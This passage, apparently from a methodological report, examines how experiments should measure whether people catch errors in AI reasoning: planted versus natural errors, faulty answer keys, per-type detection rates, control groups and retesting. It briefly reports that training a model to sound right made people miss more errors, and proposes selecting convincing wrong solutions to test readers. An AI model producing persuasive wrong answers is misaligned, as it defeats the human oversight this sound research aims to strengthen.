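Planted errors may be easier to find than the errors a model makes unprompted. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested AI code reviewers on 100 short code samples with planted bugs and 50 samples from real bug fixes in open-source projects. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs found with the share of the reviewer's reports that were correct. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

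Lijo cites this result as evidence that planted errors can overstate detection, but two other differences probably explain much of the gap. The samples with planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real ones, and the best model's scores fell steeply with length across the whole set. The answer key for the real bugs was also crude. Kumar and colleagues generated it automatically by treating any code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, although the fixes also included reformatting and other tidying. On a separate set of 50 real code changes, with an answer key curated by people, the same model scored 0.364, which is still far below 0.847 but more than five times its score on the first set of real bugs.

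Planted errors may also differ from natural ones because they tend to be in easier problems. Researchers usually plant an error in a correct solution, and models get easy problems right more often. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. Natural errors are more common in problems that the model finds hard, where readers are also more likely to be unsure.

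The detection rate also depends on how the error is planted. In Lijo's experiment, each draft covered three companies. When the planted error was a figure copied from another company, so that the same number appeared twice, the AI reviewer caught it 89% of the time. It caught other kinds of wrong figure between 44% and 67% of the time.

Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones if researchers deliberately make them subtle, as Litvak did. The only way to know which kind is harder is to test both, on problems of similar difficulty and length, and report the two detection rates separately.

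Natural errors are getting harder to collect. Lijo planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model made no errors in 140 drafts. Even when natural errors are plentiful, the choice of problems can distort the result. Kirchner and colleagues used the model's own errors but left out problems that it got right on all 128 attempts or wrong on all 128. This excluded about a third of the problems in each round. The problems it always got wrong may also have been the hardest for people to check.

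### Why include errors chosen to escape notice?

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people caught far fewer errors after training rewarded the model for sounding right. Soundness requires that readers catch errors even from a model trained this way, and an experiment that includes only ordinary errors can't show whether they would.

Experimenters can test whether people catch convincing errors without training a deceptive model. They could have a model write many wrong solutions to each problem, then show people the ones that a second model finds most convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tested their AI verifiers in a similar way, generating up to 2,560 solutions per problem and checking whether the one the verifier rated highest was correct. Selecting solutions this way would give human readers a harder test at little extra cost. The results should be reported separately because they would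 tend to understate how well people catch errors in ordinary use, most of which haven't been selected to be convincing.

### What if the answer key is wrong?

Researchers who measure error detection need to know which outputs are wrong, and experts can be mistaken about that. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished physics problems whose solutions came from specialists. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to have made several more mistakes than it had. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in some of the original solutions, and the model's answer was correct in each of these cases. They also found two problems whose wording left some conventions open, and accepted more than one answer to them.

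Mistakes like these can make a demanding standard impossible to meet. Suppose 5% of the outputs marked wrong in the answer key are right. Perfect readers will accept them, and the experimenters will count each one as a miss. The readers will score 95%, below the required 96.4%. The answer key therefore has to be considerably more accurate than the readers it is used to judge. That is hard to achieve for difficult proofs, since the competition judges in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues were wrong about 5% of the time.

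The opposite mistake, treating flawed text as correct, inflates the count of false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, planted 150 errors and treated everything else as correct, so a reviewer who found a real error already in the text was charged with a false alarm. Kirchner and colleagues' study has a subtler version of this problem. It asked contractors to judge the whole solution but graded their judgments by whether the final answer was correct. A contractor who noticed a false step in a solution with the right final answer would have been marked wrong.

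To correct the answer key, experts should recheck the cases where readers disagree with it and a random sample of the cases where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the readers' scores, because it never uncovers an error that both the readers and the answer key missed. For mathematics, a machine-checked proof can settle the matter if someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one.

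### Why report the worst type of error?

An average detection rate can hide a kind of error that readers almost never catch. Readers could reach a rate of 96.4% while missing every omission, if omissions made up no more than 3.6% of all errors.

People can be much better at catching some types of error than others. Readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps, and people checking emissions figures for Beck and colleagues caught most mistyped digits but few errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. AI judges have similar trouble. *EngTrace* describes a test of four judges on 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, that changed no digits. The judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

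Demonstrating a 96.4% detection rate for each type separately would take 81 wrong outputs per type, or 729 for the nine types that Zhou and colleagues used. Experimenters who can't collect that many can still report each type's rate with its uncertainty. They should choose the types in advance, because with enough types, one will show a low detection rate by chance.

### Does the written reasoning help?

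Readers who can solve a problem themselves may ignore the reasoning and compare answers, so their success would say nothing about problems they can't solve. Comparing three groups, all with the same amount of time, would reveal this:

- One group sees the problem, the AI's reasoning and its answer.
- Another sees only the problem and the answer.
- A third sees only the problem and has to solve it.

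If the group with the reasoning judges answers no better than the group without it, the reasoning didn't help. It may even do harm. After task-specific training in the study by Wen and colleagues, people who read the model's arguments did worse than chance, so they might have done better with the answer alone. The group that solves the problem shows whether checking is worthwhile. Its members don't need the AI if they get 97% of the answers right in the time others need to check the AI's.

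The group that sees only the answer can't name a faulty step, so the comparison has to use verdicts.

None of the experiments on AI reasoning in earlier sections had all three groups. The direct-answer format that Lim and colleagues tested comes closest to the second group. Students noticed errors in that format about as often as when the model had reasoned step by step. The extra reasoning may still have helped, because each student saw the same problem in all six formats and might have read the full reasoning before judging the direct answer. The direct answers also contained enough steps for students to say where the error was.

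### How do two published experiments score?

The table applies the seven requirements to two of the most relevant experiments. For Kirchner and colleagues, it covers the main test with 75 contractors.

| Requirement | Zhou and colleagues | Kirchner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers, time and output | Met: undergraduates, no time limit, school maths | Met: contractors, 45 seconds, no tools, school maths |
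| Detection and false alarms | Not met: one right solution per reader | Partly met: equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, but a single accuracy score |
| Faulty step named | Met | Not met |
| Realistic prevalence and length | Not met: 90% wrong, four to seven steps | Partly met: the model's own solutions, 50% wrong |
| Natural and deceptive errors | Not met: planted errors only | Partly met: natural errors, with deceptive ones only in a flawed pilot |
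| Results by type of error | Partly met: nine types, but few verdicts on each | Not met |
| Control groups | Not met | Not met |

The 50% prevalence of wrong answers in the second experiment is fairly close to the final helpful prover's error rate of about 40%. It would be much too high for a model that is wrong 20% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know which layout works best, and Kirchner and colleagues wanted to know whether a training method makes solutions easier to judge. Such comparisons need less than showing that an output is checkable, since an unrealistic prevalence of errors may affect every condition in much the same way. But their results can't be cited as evidence that people can reliably check AI reasoning. In the first experiment, students checking problems meant for children fell short of the example's 96.4% detection rate even with the best layout.

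Adding the missing pieces would not be hard for school maths. If 81 people each read five solutions at a minute apiece, the reading would take less than seven hours, and two control groups would roughly triple that. A referee spends about eight hours on a research paper, so 405 such reviews would take more than 3,000 hours of expert time. Checkability may therefore remain untested for research proofs, where it would matter most. If so, anyone who relies on human review of them should say that it is untested.

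### Is the standard too strict for low stakes?

The 1% residual error rate is only an example. If 20% of outputs are wrong, accepting a 5% residual error rate instead lowers the required detection rate from 96.4% to 81.1%. Readers can demonstrate that rate by catching 15 out of 15 wrong outputs. Someone choosing a film may not need to check the AI's suggestion.

Lijo offers a way to decide when checking is worth the effort. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, a full check of a draft took 27 minutes, and an error that reached the client took up ten hours. Checking every draft therefore saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. About 67 audited drafts without an error are enough to show that the rate is lower than that. After 140 clean drafts, the reviewer's work was no longer worthwhile. So for many everyday uses, it may be easier to show that a model is rarely wrong than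 to show that people would notice its errors.

Experimenters should report the false alarm rate along with the detection rate, whatever the stakes. The detection rate is uninformative without it, whether the AI is suggesting films or designing bridges.

### Should teams and tools count?

People seldom have to check important work alone, so the "reader" in the first requirement can be a team with software, provided that the experimenters test the whole team under the conditions it will work in. They can't calculate the team's detection rate from its members' individual rates, because readers tend to miss the same errors, as Panko's students did. The time limit should cover everyone's work, including sorting through the software's false alarms.

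If people check the output with an AI reviewer, the experiment needs another control condition in which the reviewer works alone. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. In a case like that, the tool accounts for the detection rate. The output may still be safe to use, but if the tool fails, people can't be expected to catch the errors it would have caught.

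### Does a pass expire when the model changes?

A new version of a model needs a new test, because a detection rate depends on which errors the model makes. The new version may make fewer errors but a larger share of subtle ones, and experimenters can't learn that from the old wrong outputs. They can keep the same kind of readers, instructions and scoring, and collect a new set of the model's own errors. A change in the readers or the type of problem also calls for a new test.

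Between tests, an organisation can audit a random sample of the outputs that its readers accepted. This measures the residual error rate directly, without planted errors or an estimate of how often the model is wrong. By the same formula as before, if 299 sampled outputs contain no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The auditors need to be much better than the original readers, or have much more time. If they overlook the same errors, the audit will find none, however many wrong outputs the readers accepted.
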